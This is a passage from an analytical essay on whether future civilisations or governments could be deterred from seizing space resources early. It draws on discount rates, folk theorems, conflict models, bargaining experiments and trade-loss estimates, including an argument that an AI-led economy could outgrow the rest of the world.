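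Delay also wastes the light of unused stars. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so a 10,000-year delay would waste about a millionth of its light. That loss might matter little to a power with better technology. Ord points out that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while dropping matter into a black hole can release 5.7%.

Some delays would increase what a power could do. In Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations, probes launched at 99% of light speed reach about 36 times as many galaxies as probes launched at 50%, so waiting a million years for faster probes would easily be worthwhile. A power that mainly wanted to run computers might prefer to wait much longer, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures and the universe is cooling. Ord estimates that the same energy could in principle support a trillion times as much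 computation if used 500 billion years from now. Other researchers have questioned whether this strategy would work, and the hardware may be impossible to build. Such a power would be in no hurry to use its galaxies, but it might still want to own them early.

We would lose more by waiting if another civilisation were expanding towards us. Olson (2016) found in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* that almost any such civilisation we could plausibly detect would limit our own expansion to some extent. But we would still lose little by waiting 10,000 years. If both sides expanded at the same speed, the delay would move their meeting point towards us by at most about 5,000 light years, which is tiny if the other civilisation started hundreds of millions of light years away. All these figures also assume that the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating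 roughly as the standard model predicts. We could lose less by waiting if it stopped accelerating, but might have far less time to do anything if it accelerated much faster.

An impatient power would lose much more by waiting. The next table shows how much of the present value of its share a power would lose at different discount rates.

| Yearly discount rate | Loss from waiting 100 years | Loss from waiting 10,000 years |
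|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | almost everything |
| 0.1% | 10% | almost everything |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0% (only galaxies moving out of reach) | 0.000002% | 0.0002% |

In the earlier example, a discount rate of 0.1% was low enough to deter a power from seizing resources for a one-time gain of 2,000. But a power with that rate would lose nearly all the value of its share by waiting through a 10,000-year reflection, so the earlier start would become a major reason to seize. It would lose only a tenth over 100 years, which is a good argument for a short reflection. Bostrom adds that people who mainly want to benefit those already alive have a reason to hurry, since the living might die before the resources arrived.

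A power patient enough to wait would still gain a larger share and insurance against a rival seizing first. The size of the larger share depends on how much the power can take before the others respond, and the value of the insurance depends on how far it trusts them. If it thought the chance of a rival seizing first was 90% instead of 10%, the insurance would be worth 18 percentage points instead of 2. At 90%, even a power with no lead (f and s both 25%) that was content with its share would have a strong reason to seize.

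### What the resources are for

The calculations above treat 60% of the resources as 2.4 times as good as 25%. This is right for a power whose values are linear in resources, meaning that twice as much is twice as good. Total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total wellbeing, is one example of such values. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* notes that value has no upper limit on this view, because more happy people always add value.

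Most people value each addition to their material goods less than the one before. If a power's values are logarithmic, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same value, so going from 1 unit to 10 is as good as going from 10 to 100. If its values are bounded, no quantity of resources can be worth more to it than some fixed limit.

The table compares these three kinds of values. A power's present resources are set at 1 unit and the resources at stake at a billion units, which is roughly the ratio of the Sun's whole output to the sunlight that reaches Earth. The formula for bounded values is x/(1 + x), where x is the quantity of resources. With its present 1 unit, a power with bounded values is already halfway to the maximum value of 1.

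| Values | Gain from 1 unit to a billion | Gain from 50% to 90% of the billion | Loss from 50% to 5% of the billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 billion | 400 million | 450 million |
| Logarithmic (base 10) | 9 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Bounded | 0.5 | 0.0000000009 | 0.00000002 |

The three scales have different units, so values can be compared only within a row. For the linear power, raising its share from 50% to 90% is worth 40% as much as the whole billionfold increase. For the logarithmic power it is worth about 3% as much, and for the bounded power about two billionths as much. A bounded power that can count on even a small share of the Sun has almost nothing to gain by seizing more.

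The logarithmic power would lose about four times as much utility by falling from 50% of the resources to 5% as it would gain by rising to 90%, so insurance against that loss could tempt it more than the larger share. It would also avoid risky seizures. Suppose an attempt had a 60% chance of winning 90% of the resources and a 40% chance of leaving the power with 5%. The average result would be 56%, so a linear power that could have 50% by waiting would take the gamble, while a logarithmic power would wait.

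Diminishing returns also make it far easier to deter a power from taking a one-time gain. Suppose a power could use the billion units for a single year, after which exclusion would permanently leave it with a fifth less than it has now. By the condition derived earlier, a linear power would hold back only if its discount rate were below 0.00000002%. A logarithmic power would hold back at any rate up to about 1.1%, and a bounded power at any rate up to about 11%. But deterrence works here only because the power has to give the resources back. If it could keep them, it would be richer in every later year despite the exclusion, so any power that prefers more to less would be tempted, unless exclusion deprived it of something that resources could not replace.

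A future power's values are hard to predict. Keeping a fixed population healthy and comfortable, or preserving a few beautiful places, would take only a minute fraction of the resources in space. Creating as many happy lives as possible would take all of them. A self-interested power might want few resources or many. Bostrom remarks that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money, but he thinks future technology might turn extra resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, whose value need not diminish so quickly.

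Some governments would also want to be stronger than their neighbours, and for them their share of the resources matters more than the quantity. Abundance would not reduce this temptation, because a government that went from half the resources to 90% would turn an equal into a rival with a ninth of its strength, whether there were ten stars or a billion.

Powers with different kinds of values could be easy to reconcile. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine one group that wants a pleasant, familiar kind of society and another made up of total utilitarians. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take all the other galaxies, each gets nearly everything it wants. Two groups with linear values would usually be much harder to reconcile, even if their ideals looked similar. If each wants to devote the universe to worshipping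 a different god, every galaxy that one group gets is a loss to the other.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that as people become very wealthy and satisfy their other desires, they may turn to those with the most slowly diminishing returns, whether altruistic or selfish. Suppose a government has the bounded values in the table, but also gets a millionth of a point from every unit of resources. With its present single unit, it gets 0.5 points from the bounded part and 0.000001 from the linear part, so it would seem easy to satisfy. But if it were deciding whether to raise its share of the billion units from 50% to 90%, the linear part would add 400 points and the bounded part about a billionth of a point. It would then be almost as tempted as a government with only linear values.

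## Why patience stops helping when the gain is permanent

The deterrence condition, G ≤ δ(c − p)/(1 − δ), assumes that a seizure pays off for only one year. If a power can keep what it seizes, patience makes both the seizure more valuable and the punishment more painful.

### A gain that never ends

Suppose the seized resources add g to the power's payoff every year, starting at once. Waiting is still worth c/(1 − δ). Seizing brings c + g in the first year and p + g in every later year, since the others can stop trading with the power but cannot take the resources back. Waiting is at least as good as seizing if

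c/(1 − δ) ≥ c + g + δ(p + g)/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ turns the right side into (1 − δ)c + δp + g. Subtracting the terms in c and p from both sides leaves

**g ≤ δ(c − p).**

As δ approaches 1, this condition becomes g ≤ c − p. A perfectly patient power compares what it gets each year under the agreement, c, with what it would get each year after breaking it, p + g. If p + g is larger, the power will break the agreement however patient it is.

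The table uses the earlier example, in which c is 10 and p is 8.

| Discount factor, δ | Largest one-time gain that exclusion deters | Largest permanent gain (per year) that exclusion deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 198 | 1.98 |
| 0.999 | 1,998 | 1.998 |
| approaching 1 | no limit | 2 |

Raising δ from 0.99 to 0.999 lets exclusion deter a one-time gain about ten times as large, but a permanent gain less than 1% larger. If the new resources took a year to become productive, the gain and the punishment would begin together, and the condition would be g ≤ c − p regardless of how patient the power is.

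A seizure also raises the violator's minmax payoff. Before the seizure, the power could produce 8 a year alone, so the others could hold it to 8. If it seizes resources worth 5 a year and nobody can break through its defences, it can produce 13 alone. Even the harshest punishment then leaves it better off than the 10 it got by cooperating.

A cleverer punishment won't help, because Abreu's penal codes can push a violator down to its minmax payoff but no lower, and that payoff is now 13. The fine that worked against a one-time gain fails for the same reason. Readmission would raise the violator's payoff from 13 to 15, so it would pay at most 2 a year to be let back in, which would still leave it 3 a year better off than before the violation.

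### What the folk theorems leave out

The standard folk theorem assumes that the players face the same game in every round. A stochastic game is more general because it has a "state" that carries over from one round to the next and that the players' moves can change. For the powers, the state would be who owns which star systems.

Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, proved that the folk theorem extends to many, but not all, games of this kind. Renault and Ziliotto (2014), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, explain that Dutta assumed the starting state does not affect, in the long run, the payoffs the players can reach together or any player's minmax payoff. A permanent seizure violates this assumption because it raises the seizer's minmax payoff from 8 to 13 and keeps it there.

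Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, use a related condition. They call a game irreducible if no single player can prevent the others from eventually bringing about any given state. One of their examples is an industry in which firms learn by making sales and gradually forget what they have learned. A firm can get ahead by cheating, but its lead fades, so the others can punish it later from a roughly equal position.

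The opposite is an absorbing state, which the game never leaves once it enters. Fudenberg and Yamamoto exclude these states because they can make an endless game behave like a game played once. Any one-shot game can be rewritten as the first round of an infinite game that then moves to a state where nothing the players do matters. The game goes on forever, but players can't punish anyone after the first round. The seizure of space would be somewhat less extreme, since the others could still withhold cooperation, but who owns what might be decided only once.

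When moves are irreversible, cooperation may still be possible, but patience no longer guarantees it. Renault and Ziliotto give an example with two players. Either can end the game early by taking half of the pie in every future round and leaving the other with nothing. If neither does so, the only way to give both at least half is for one to have the whole pie for a certain number of rounds and the other to have it from then on. This works only if the first player's rounds are worth exactly half of the total, which happens when δ is 0.5, 0.707, 0.794 and so on, but not at any value in between. As δ approaches 1, cooperation therefore keeps switching between possible and impossible.

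### The share condition

The values of c, p and g are hard to guess for a civilisation that owns galaxies, so it is easier to think about shares.

Let R be the total resources at stake. If everyone waits, a power ends up with a share s of them and goes on cooperating with the others. If it seizes first, it ends up with a share f, but exclusion costs it a fraction L of what those resources would otherwise produce. A very patient power cares almost entirely about the long run, so it compares sR with f(1 − L)R. Exclusion deters it only if f(1 − L)R ≤ sR, or

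**f(1 − L) ≤ s.**

This is the condition g ≤ c − p in other units, with sR in place of c and f(1 − L)R in place of p + g.

The total, R, cancels out, so the same condition applies whether the powers are dividing the asteroid belt or 20 billion galaxies. A larger prize is more tempting, but the penalty grows in proportion to it, because exclusion reduces the output of everything the violator owns, including what it has just seized.

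Solving for L gives the smallest exclusion loss that keeps a power waiting, 1 − s/f.

| Situation | Share from waiting, s | Share from seizing, f | Smallest L that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal powers, small first-mover advantage | 50% | 60% | 17% |
| Two equal powers, large first-mover advantage | 50% | 90% | 44% |
| A leader that expects its rivals to catch up | 25% | 60% | 58% |
| Ten equal powers | 10% | 30% | 67% |

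The loss of output needed to deter a power from seizing depends only on the ratio of f to s. It is half for a power that could double its share by seizing, and two thirds for one that could triple it. Equal division is therefore harder to protect among many powers, because each expects only a small share. If a single power could take everything, exclusion would have to reduce its output by 50% with two equal powers, 90% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

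A loss of 17% seems achievable. A loss of 67% would mean that two thirds of what a power can do with its own resources depends on its neighbours, which is a demanding assumption for a power that owns three tenths of the reachable universe. The actual size of L and how large f could get before the others responded are both empirical questions.

### What the share condition assumes

The condition depends on several assumptions:

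- The power is so patient that the wait itself costs it almost nothing.
- It can hold what it seizes forever, at negligible cost, and the shares never change afterwards.
- Exclusion takes the same fraction of its output however much it owns.
- All the others take part in the exclusion, and they never readmit the violator.
- If the power waits, it is certain to get s and to keep the others' cooperation.

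Dropping the first assumption makes deterrence harder. Over a 100-year reflection, a power with an annual discount rate of 0.1% discounts its future share by about a tenth. If seized resources would yield their value at once, the smallest L for two equal powers with f at 60% rises from 17% to 25%, and over a 1,000-year reflection it rises to 69%. More patience lowers these figures, but never below 17%.

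Proportional losses are a generous assumption. Suppose an excluded power instead loses a fixed amount, such as everything it now gains from trade. On the earlier scale, its present resources are 1 unit and the prize is a billion. Raising its share from 50% to 60% would add 100 million units, so the loss of its present trade would be trivial. The loss stays proportional only if cooperation raises the productivity of the billionth unit of resources as much as it raised that of the first. Shared knowledge might do this, since a better reactor design improves every reactor a power owns. Imported materials probably would not, because a power with more stars needs them less.

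The shape of a power's values makes no difference if exclusion deprives it only of resources and it is certain of both outcomes. A power with bounded values still prefers the equivalent of 54% of the galaxies to 50%, though only very slightly. But exclusion might also deprive it of something that resources cannot replace, such as the company of other civilisations. Then L is a fraction of its welfare, and R no longer cancels out. For the power with bounded values in the earlier table, losing less than a billionth of its welfare would outweigh the gain from raising its share from 50% to 90%, while a power with linear values would have to lose 44%.

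The assumption that exclusion never ends matters most for patient powers, because they are harder to deter when exclusion is temporary and the gain is permanent. Suppose the others exclude a violator for a century, halving its output, and then readmit it and let it keep everything it seized. A violator with a discount rate of 1% loses about 32% of the value of its future. At 0.1% it loses about 5%, and at 0.01% only 0.5%. If the agreed division were close at hand and f were 60%, a century of exclusion would deter only the power with the 1% rate.

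A power may also doubt that the agreed division will ever happen. If two equal powers each think the other might seize first and leave them only the remainder, each one's expected share from waiting is the average of 50% and that remainder, weighted by their probabilities. The table shows the smallest L that keeps a power waiting if it values resources linearly.

| Share from seizing, f | Division certain | 80% chance of the division | 50% chance of the division |
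|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 20% | 25% |
| 90% | 44% | 53% | 67% |

These figures are slightly too low, because a victim of seizure would also lose its trade with the seizer. Doubt is most damaging when the first mover can take nearly everything.

### Models in which patience leads to war

Economists who study conflict have concluded that patience can destroy a peace that less patient rivals would keep. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, showed this in a model where rivals' present choices affect their later resources. The "shadow of the future" is the influence of expected later dealings on what people do now. In the model, waste increases with the weight rivals give to the future, their initial resources, how fast those resources could grow, and how effective conflict is. The result about growth is worrying for space, which has more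 room for growth than anything states have fought over before.

Michelle Garfinkel and Skaperdas developed the idea in 2000 with a model of two sides that arm themselves and then either settle or fight. Fighting is destructive, but it gives the winner an advantage later, so fighting becomes more attractive as the sides care more about the future.

*The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023, revised 2025) presents the most detailed model of this kind. Two countries contest a resource that renews each period. They choose how heavily to arm, then either divide the resource or fight over it. The model assumes that diplomacy never fails, so the countries always find the best equilibrium open to them, and any war that still occurs is not caused by misunderstanding.

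Suppose first that neither country can eliminate the other and that fighting destroys nothing. If both stay unarmed, each gets half of the resource (c = 0.5). A country that secretly builds a few weapons can take all of it once, gaining an extra half (G = 0.5). After that, both arm heavily, and each gets the equivalent of a quarter (p = 0.25). As in the ordinary folk theorem, unarmed peace is an equilibrium if the countries are patient enough, which here means that δ is at least 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3.

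Caro-Burnett and colleagues then add an opportunity, arising at random, for the winner of a war to eliminate the loser permanently by paying a fixed cost. As δ approaches 1, lasting peace becomes impossible. The winner pays once but owns the whole resource forever, so a patient enough country will always find this worthwhile. The countries can still cooperate until the opportunity arrives, but then they fight. Just before that war they spend so much on weapons that, in the limit, each can expect the equivalent of only a quarter of the resource, compared with half under lasting peace.

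The result reverses if elimination is temporary, so that the loser has some chance of recovering each period. Countries that are patient enough can then keep an unarmed peace permanently, because the winner expects to be punished eventually. Less patient countries may still be unable to avoid war if eliminating a rival takes few resources. Even when they can avoid war, they sometimes do better by cooperating only between wars, because deterring every war would take too many weapons.

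The same reversal applies to seized resources. Suppose a seizer has a yearly chance h of losing what it took, while its exclusion lasts forever. In continuous time, the condition becomes

g ≤ (c − p)(1 + h/r).

When c − p is 2, exclusion can't deter a seizure that permanently gains 5 a year. If the seizer has a 1% chance of losing the resources each year, and so keeps them for a century on average, exclusion deters any power with a discount rate below about 0.67%. If it keeps them for 100,000 years on average, the rate has to be below about 0.00067%. Patience helps only if the power cares about the future well after it loses the resources, and under defence dominance it might never lose them.

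All of these war models involve defeating a rival, which defence dominance rules out. Unlike an eliminated country, the victims of a seizure in space survive and can still refuse to cooperate. Exclusion can therefore deter even a perfectly patient power if L is large enough, so the models are too pessimistic in this respect. On the other hand, war is a gamble, while taking an empty star system may involve hardly any risk. As in the models, the prize still lasts as long as the punishment, so caring more about the future does not give the punishment more weight relative to the prize.

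Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2015), in *Trade Openness and the Settlement of Domestic Disputes*, added trade to a model of two groups fighting over oil-rich land within one country. Large gains from trade can make a settlement better for both groups than war, but the more the groups value the future, the more likely it is that war is the only equilibrium. The model does not test exclusion from trade, because the groups trade with the outside world and the winner continues to do so after the war. It also assumes that the winner keeps the land forever, which Garfinkel and Syropoulos acknowledge is important.

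### Choosing between a settlement and a fight

In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) tested whether people respond to these incentives. They recruited 72 students through a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, and paired them to compete for a prize of 100 points per round. Each player paid 30 points for the equivalent of weapons. If both chose to split the prize, each was left with 20 points in every round after paying for weapons. If either chose to fight, a computer picked the winner at random. The fight destroyed 30 points of the first round's prize. From the second round on, the winner got the full 100 points without paying for weapons, and the loser got nothing.

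In this game, the pair loses 60 points to weapons in every round of peace. If they fight, they lose 60 points to weapons in the first round only, plus 30 points from the fight itself. Fighting is therefore better on average if the chance of another round is above one third.

| Chance of another round | Average payoff from splitting | Average payoff from fighting | Players who chose to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
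| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% |

Dal Bó had used the same three probabilities in his prisoner's dilemma experiments and found more cooperation when the future mattered more, whereas here people fought more. The increase from 27% was highly significant, but the difference between 63% and 66% was not, even though fighting had become much more profitable. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some players may have been avoiding risk.

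The experiment shows that people can recognise when a permanent advantage is worth a fight. It is weaker evidence about whether a threat could have restrained them, because each player made only one choice per game and the loser had no way to retaliate. The result also depends on weapons being expensive to maintain during peace. If each side's weapons cost 1 point per round instead of 30, fighting would be the better choice only when the chance of another round was above 94%. Defence dominance should make weapons cheaper in this way, so galactic powers would have little reason to eliminate a rival just to save money, and their main temptation would be the resources themselves.

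### Bargaining over the shares

So far s has been fixed, but the powers would have to agree on it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that patience makes agreement harder. States usually have to choose among several possible agreements before they can enforce one. If they expect an agreement to last, they have reason to hold out for better terms, because they will live with those terms for a long time.

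In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals. One deal gives the first state a share x, and the other gives it a smaller share y. Each state holds out for the deal it prefers until one of them concedes, and both bear the costs of not cooperating in the meantime, c₁ and c₂ a year. In any equilibrium where they don't agree at once, the expected delay is

(x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

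Suppose the choice is between a 60–40 split and a 40–60 split, and that each state loses 0.1 a year while they argue. The expected delay is then 0.2/r, which is 20 years at a discount rate of 1%, 200 years at 0.1%, and 20,000 years at 0.001%. As r falls, the better deal is worth more and another year's delay does less harm, so both sides hold out for longer. The model also has equilibria in which one side gives way immediately, so patient states need not argue for thousands of years.

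A slow negotiation need not matter in a long reflection, provided the powers leave space alone while they negotiate. If they agree to wait first and settle the shares later, each will be unsure what its share will be, which makes seizure more tempting. Settling the shares first would remove that uncertainty, but the agreement to wait might then take centuries to reach, and nothing would stop a seizure in the meantime.

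Fearon also found that unequal deals between equally powerful states are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has more to gain by breaking the deal. The share condition implies the same. If two equal powers could each seize 60%, a 50–50 division survives if L is at least 17%, but a 60–40 division requires 33%, because the power promised only 40% must be deterred.

The shares may also be hard to keep stable if the powers' relative strength changes. Tingley studied a problem of this kind in a laboratory experiment, *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011). In each round, two players, A and B, divided a pie worth 1 point. A proposed a division, and B accepted or rejected it. If B rejected it, both lost 0.2 points, and a lottery gave one of them the whole pie in that round and all later ones. B had a 70% chance of winning the lottery in the first round but only a 30% chance after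 that. A could make a generous offer in the first round but could not commit to making one later, when B was weaker.

When the chance of another round is 0.7, B should reject every first offer. Even if A gives up the whole pie in the first round, B can expect only 0.24 points in each later round, for a total of about 1.6, while the lottery is worth about 2.1. When the chance of another round is 0.3, B's later weakness matters less, and B should accept any first offer above about 0.73.

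Tingley ran each version with 36 people, who played a series of opponents and then repeated the series. In the first series, they rejected about the same proportion of first offers in both versions. In the second, they rejected 51% when the chance of another round was 0.3 and 63% when it was 0.7, a difference that could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). The effect was much clearer for generous offers of 0.7 or more, where the rejection rates were 35% and 61%. The players seem to have learned from experience to worry about the future. But they rejected many offers that they should have accepted under the theory, so they were probably not thinking only about their later bargaining strength.

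B's position resembles that of a power with a temporary lead in space. The leader in the earlier example could seize 60% of the resources now but would get only 25% by waiting. If exclusion would reduce its output by a fifth, it would keep waiting only if the others promised it at least 48%. They would have to honour that promise when the leader produced only a quarter of the world's output and could no longer seize 60%.

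## What exclusion from cooperation would cost a self-sufficient power

The leader's loss of a fifth of its output in that example was only an assumption. The exclusion loss, L, depends on how much a power gets from the others and how well it could replace what it gets. Nobody can measure this for powers that own star systems. But economists have estimated what present-day countries would lose if they stopped trading, and the estimated losses for large countries are surprisingly small.

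### The cost of losing all trade

A country that stops importing has to make do with domestic substitutes. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that in a large family of models the cost depends on only two numbers. One is λ, the share of the country's spending that goes to domestic goods. The other is the trade elasticity, ε, which measures how readily buyers switch between foreign and domestic goods. If ε is 5, a 1% rise in the cost of trading cuts imports by about 5% relative to purchases of domestic goods. The fraction of real income that a country would lose by ending all trade is

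**L = 1 − λ^(1/ε).**

The formula follows from the simplest model in the family, in which each country makes one distinctive good and people like variety. Suppose a worker earns 1, and let P be the price of a basket that gives the worker a fixed amount of satisfaction. Without trade, the basket contains only the domestic good and costs 1. With trade, a cheaper mixture gives the same satisfaction, so P is below 1. The worker can afford 1/P baskets with trade and one without it, so ending trade reduces real income by a fraction 1 − P. In this model λ = P^ε, so P = λ^(1/ε) and the loss is 1 − λ^(1/ε).

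In richer models, countries specialise in what they do best, or only the most productive firms export. These models give the same formula under certain assumptions, such as balanced trade and profits that are a constant share of revenue.

In 2000, imports made up 7% of US spending, so λ was 0.93. Earlier studies had put ε between 5 and 10. From these values, Arkolakis and colleagues calculated that losing all trade would cost the country between 0.7% and 1.4% of its income. A small economy that spent 40% on imports would lose between 5% and 10% by the same formula.

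The share condition from the previous section requires far more than this. Exclusion deters a very patient power only if L is at least 1 − s/f, where s is the share it expects from waiting and f the share it could seize. Putting the trade formula into that condition shows how much a power would have to import for exclusion to deter it.

| Situation | Smallest L that deters | Imports as a share of spending, if ε = 5 | Imports as a share of spending, if ε = 2 |
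|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal powers, f = 60% | 17% | 60% | 31% |
| Two equal powers, f = 90% | 44% | 95% | 69% |
| A leader that expects its rivals to catch up | 58% | 99% | 83% |
| Ten equal powers, f = 30% | 67% | 99.6% | 89% |

Few large economies import close to even the lowest of these shares. If exclusion caused a loss of 1.4%, it would deter a power that otherwise expected half of space only if that power could seize no more than 50.7%.

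More detailed estimates are higher. *The US Gains from Trade* (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2018) reviews estimates for the United States that range from 2% to 8% of GDP. One reason is that an average elasticity hides goods that are very hard to replace. Suppose a country imports 7% of what it buys, but 5% of its spending goes to critical goods, such as advanced chips, half of which come from abroad. If ε is 0.5 for the critical goods and 5 for everything else, losing all trade costs 7.6% of income, compared with 1.4% if ε is 5 throughout. Even a loss of 8% would protect an equal division between two powers only if neither could seize more than about 54% of the total.

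Large economies lose less from exclusion than small ones because they already make most things for themselves. A power that had just doubled its resources would probably need its neighbours less than before, so L might be smaller after the seizure than when the others made their threat.

### Losses before a country has adjusted

The formula compares a country's position with trade to its position once it has finished adapting to the loss of trade. Its position while it adapts could be much worse. In his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson points out that no country could make advanced computer chips alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print the chips.

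Liu and Yang (2024), in *International Power*, model why this gives trading partners leverage over each other. Firms first invest and place orders. A political dispute may then arise, when it is too late for a buyer to find another supplier. The seller's government can threaten to cut off trade and demand concessions, and the buyer's government can threaten to retaliate. The outcome depends on which side relies more on the other. A small economy can have the advantage, depending on what it sells. Taiwan has leverage over many larger countries because of its semiconductors, and China has leverage over Germany because of a few minerals that are hard to replace.

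Liu and Yang compared trade dependence between countries with records of 19 million diplomatic events. When trade between two countries became more lopsided, their governments met and negotiated significantly more. Depending on a partner's exports had a stronger effect than depending on the partner as a customer. A country that loses its suppliers has to go without, while one that loses a customer can often sell to someone else or use the goods itself. This suggests that the powers would harm a violator more by refusing to supply it than by refusing to buy from it.

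But governments prepare for disputes. Liu and Yang studied close elections that the ruling party lost, because these can suddenly sour relations with another country. When relations worsened, countries built up their trade leverage over each other. In the model, they also use industrial policy to depend less on likely adversaries. A power that planned to seize resources could spend decades doing the same, and a long reflection would give it plenty of time.

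A temporary loss, even from a boycott lasting a century, matters less to a more patient power. Suppose exclusion cut a power's output by two thirds for ten years, until it had replaced everything it used to import. At a discount rate of 1%, this would be as bad as permanently losing about 6% of its output, but at a rate of 0.1%, it would be as bad as losing only 0.7%. Broken supply chains could therefore deter a government that cares mostly about the next few decades, but not the patient powers that the folk theorem was supposed to restrain.

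### Why a leader might cut itself off

Davidson considers a country that would choose to bear such a loss. He starts from the possibility that advanced AI will make growth accelerate. If AI and robots can do all kinds of work, an economy can turn output into more workers, who produce more output, so a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one. When countries trade, their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. A country with 25% of world output could not outgrow a bloc of all the other countries. In Davidson's simple growth equation, the bloc would take only about a third as long to reach any very large size.

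A country with more than half of world output could stay ahead without trade. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar increase would take the United States to about 70%. If it then stopped trading and every country's output temporarily fell to a third of its former level, the United States would still produce more than half of the total and be on course to outgrow everyone else.

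A threefold fall is a loss of 67%, exactly what the share condition requires to deter one of ten equal powers that could each seize 30%. The condition requires a permanent loss, though, and Davidson expects this one to be brief. An economy growing 3% a year would need 37 years to triple, one that doubled every year would need about 19 months, and one that doubled every week would need about 11 days. He argues that a few weeks of slower growth might seem worth accepting for dominance over rival nations.

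A leader might avoid even that loss. Its rivals would know that it could manage without them, so it could perhaps bargain for continued trade on terms that still let it pull ahead. It could also withdraw gradually, so that its growth slowed but its output never fell, which Davidson finds especially plausible. Gradual withdrawal would be a good strategy for a power that meant to seize resources later, because there would be little trade left to stop by the time the others had something to punish.

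Davidson's main doubt about his own argument is technological diffusion, because a leader has to discover new technologies while followers can copy them. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for part of the twentieth century by copying, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. A leader could try to keep its discoveries to itself, but it would have to stop spies and hackers and prevent rivals from taking apart even one exported robot. Its own companies would also be competing to sell the technology abroad.

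Trade would be very valuable. American AI systems could direct German workers and factories, for example, and both countries would gain. Davidson expects most manufacturing after the arrival of human-level AI to happen outside the United States, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. Losing access to foreign factories would badly hurt a leader that depended on them. But those factories would be making robots that can copy themselves, and a power with a few of these robots could eventually build its own industry. Exclusion would probably be most effective before then.

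Diffusion also helps an excluded power. If a leader can't stop its rivals from copying its inventions, the rivals probably can't stop a violator from copying theirs. A ban on sharing knowledge might slow the violator down, but would harm it less than losing access to all of everyone else's discoveries.

### Goods that take centuries to arrive

Powers in different star systems would have even less reason to trade goods. In *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, written in 1978 and published as Krugman (2010), the economist Paul Krugman gave what he called a serious analysis of a ridiculous subject. He asked how to charge interest on a cargo that travels at close to light speed, given that less time passes on the ship than on the planets. He concluded that interest should be based on the time that passes on the planets, because a merchant could have bought a bond at home instead and earned interest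 over that time.

If interest is the only cost of shipping and competition removes all profit, the price of a foreign good relative to local goods is (1 + r)^(2N) times what it is where the foreign good was made. Here r is the interest rate and N is the length of a one-way trip in years. The exponent is 2N because a merchant has to send one cargo out and bring another back. The table assumes ships that travel at half the speed of light.

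| Distance | Round trip | Price multiple at 1% interest | At 0.1% | At 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 light years | 16 years | 1.17 | 1.02 | 1.0002 |
| 100 light years | 400 years | 54 | 1.5 | 1.004 |
| 50,000 light years | 200,000 years | prohibitive | prohibitive | 7.4 |

Krugman also showed that competition would equalise interest rates between planets, even though nobody could buy and sell in both places at once. If most investors were very patient, interest rates would presumably be low, making long-distance trade cheaper. A power would then have more trade to lose, so in this respect patience helps deterrence.

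Yet it is hard to think of goods worth sending. Stars provide energy everywhere, and most planetary systems should contain the common elements. A civilisation that can build what it wants from local rock needs only the design of a machine, which can be sent by radio. Most of what distant powers could usefully exchange would therefore be information, along with promises about how each will behave.

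### Knowledge and safety

Shared knowledge is a more promising source of leverage than trade in goods, because the losses from slower growth compound. Suppose powers that share their research grow by 2% a year, and an excluded power grows by 1.9%. After 1,000 years, the excluded power would produce about 62% less than it would have otherwise, a loss large enough to deter even the leader that could turn a 25% share into 60%.

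But a power can't keep growing at this rate for long. After about 1,080 years at 2% a year, its output would be two billion times as large, which is roughly the ratio between the Sun's total energy output and the sunlight that reaches Earth. If growth then stopped because there was nothing useful left to invent and no more energy to collect, the excluded power would reach the same level about 56 years after the others. That delay would matter little to a power that planned for millions of years.

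A mature civilisation might always want new art, history and philosophy from other societies, or news from places it will never visit. However much art a seizer produced, it could not produce what another society would have made. This could be a serious loss for a power that mostly wanted to understand the universe or keep company with other minds. It could also hinder a long reflection, which is meant to find out what is valuable, because a power that stopped talking to everyone else would have fewer people to correct its mistakes.

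The powers would also need protection from dangers that none of them could escape alone, which might include a hostile alien civilisation, self-copying machines that had got out of control, or an experiment that could damage the whole region. Joint monitoring and early warning would be very valuable, and a single power could not fully replace them however many stars it owned, because it could not inspect its neighbours' laboratories. These may be the benefits that a power most needs from its neighbours, but the neighbours could not easily withhold them as a penalty. If they refused to warn a violator about runaway machines, the machines might overrun its systems and then spread to theirs.

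### Trades between different moral aims

In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask which reasons for trade would survive in a technologically advanced society. Some would weaken. Investors now trade partly because they disagree about the future, and they might disagree less if they all had excellent AI advice. But groups would still want different things. One might value habitable planets, another beautiful nebulae, and a third might care especially about our own solar system. Some might want goods soon, while others wouldn't mind waiting. Groups could also differ in their willingness to take risks that no technology can remove, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

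Most of these differences would do little to deter a seizure, because a power that seizes the systems it values most, such as those with habitable planets, no longer needs to trade for them.

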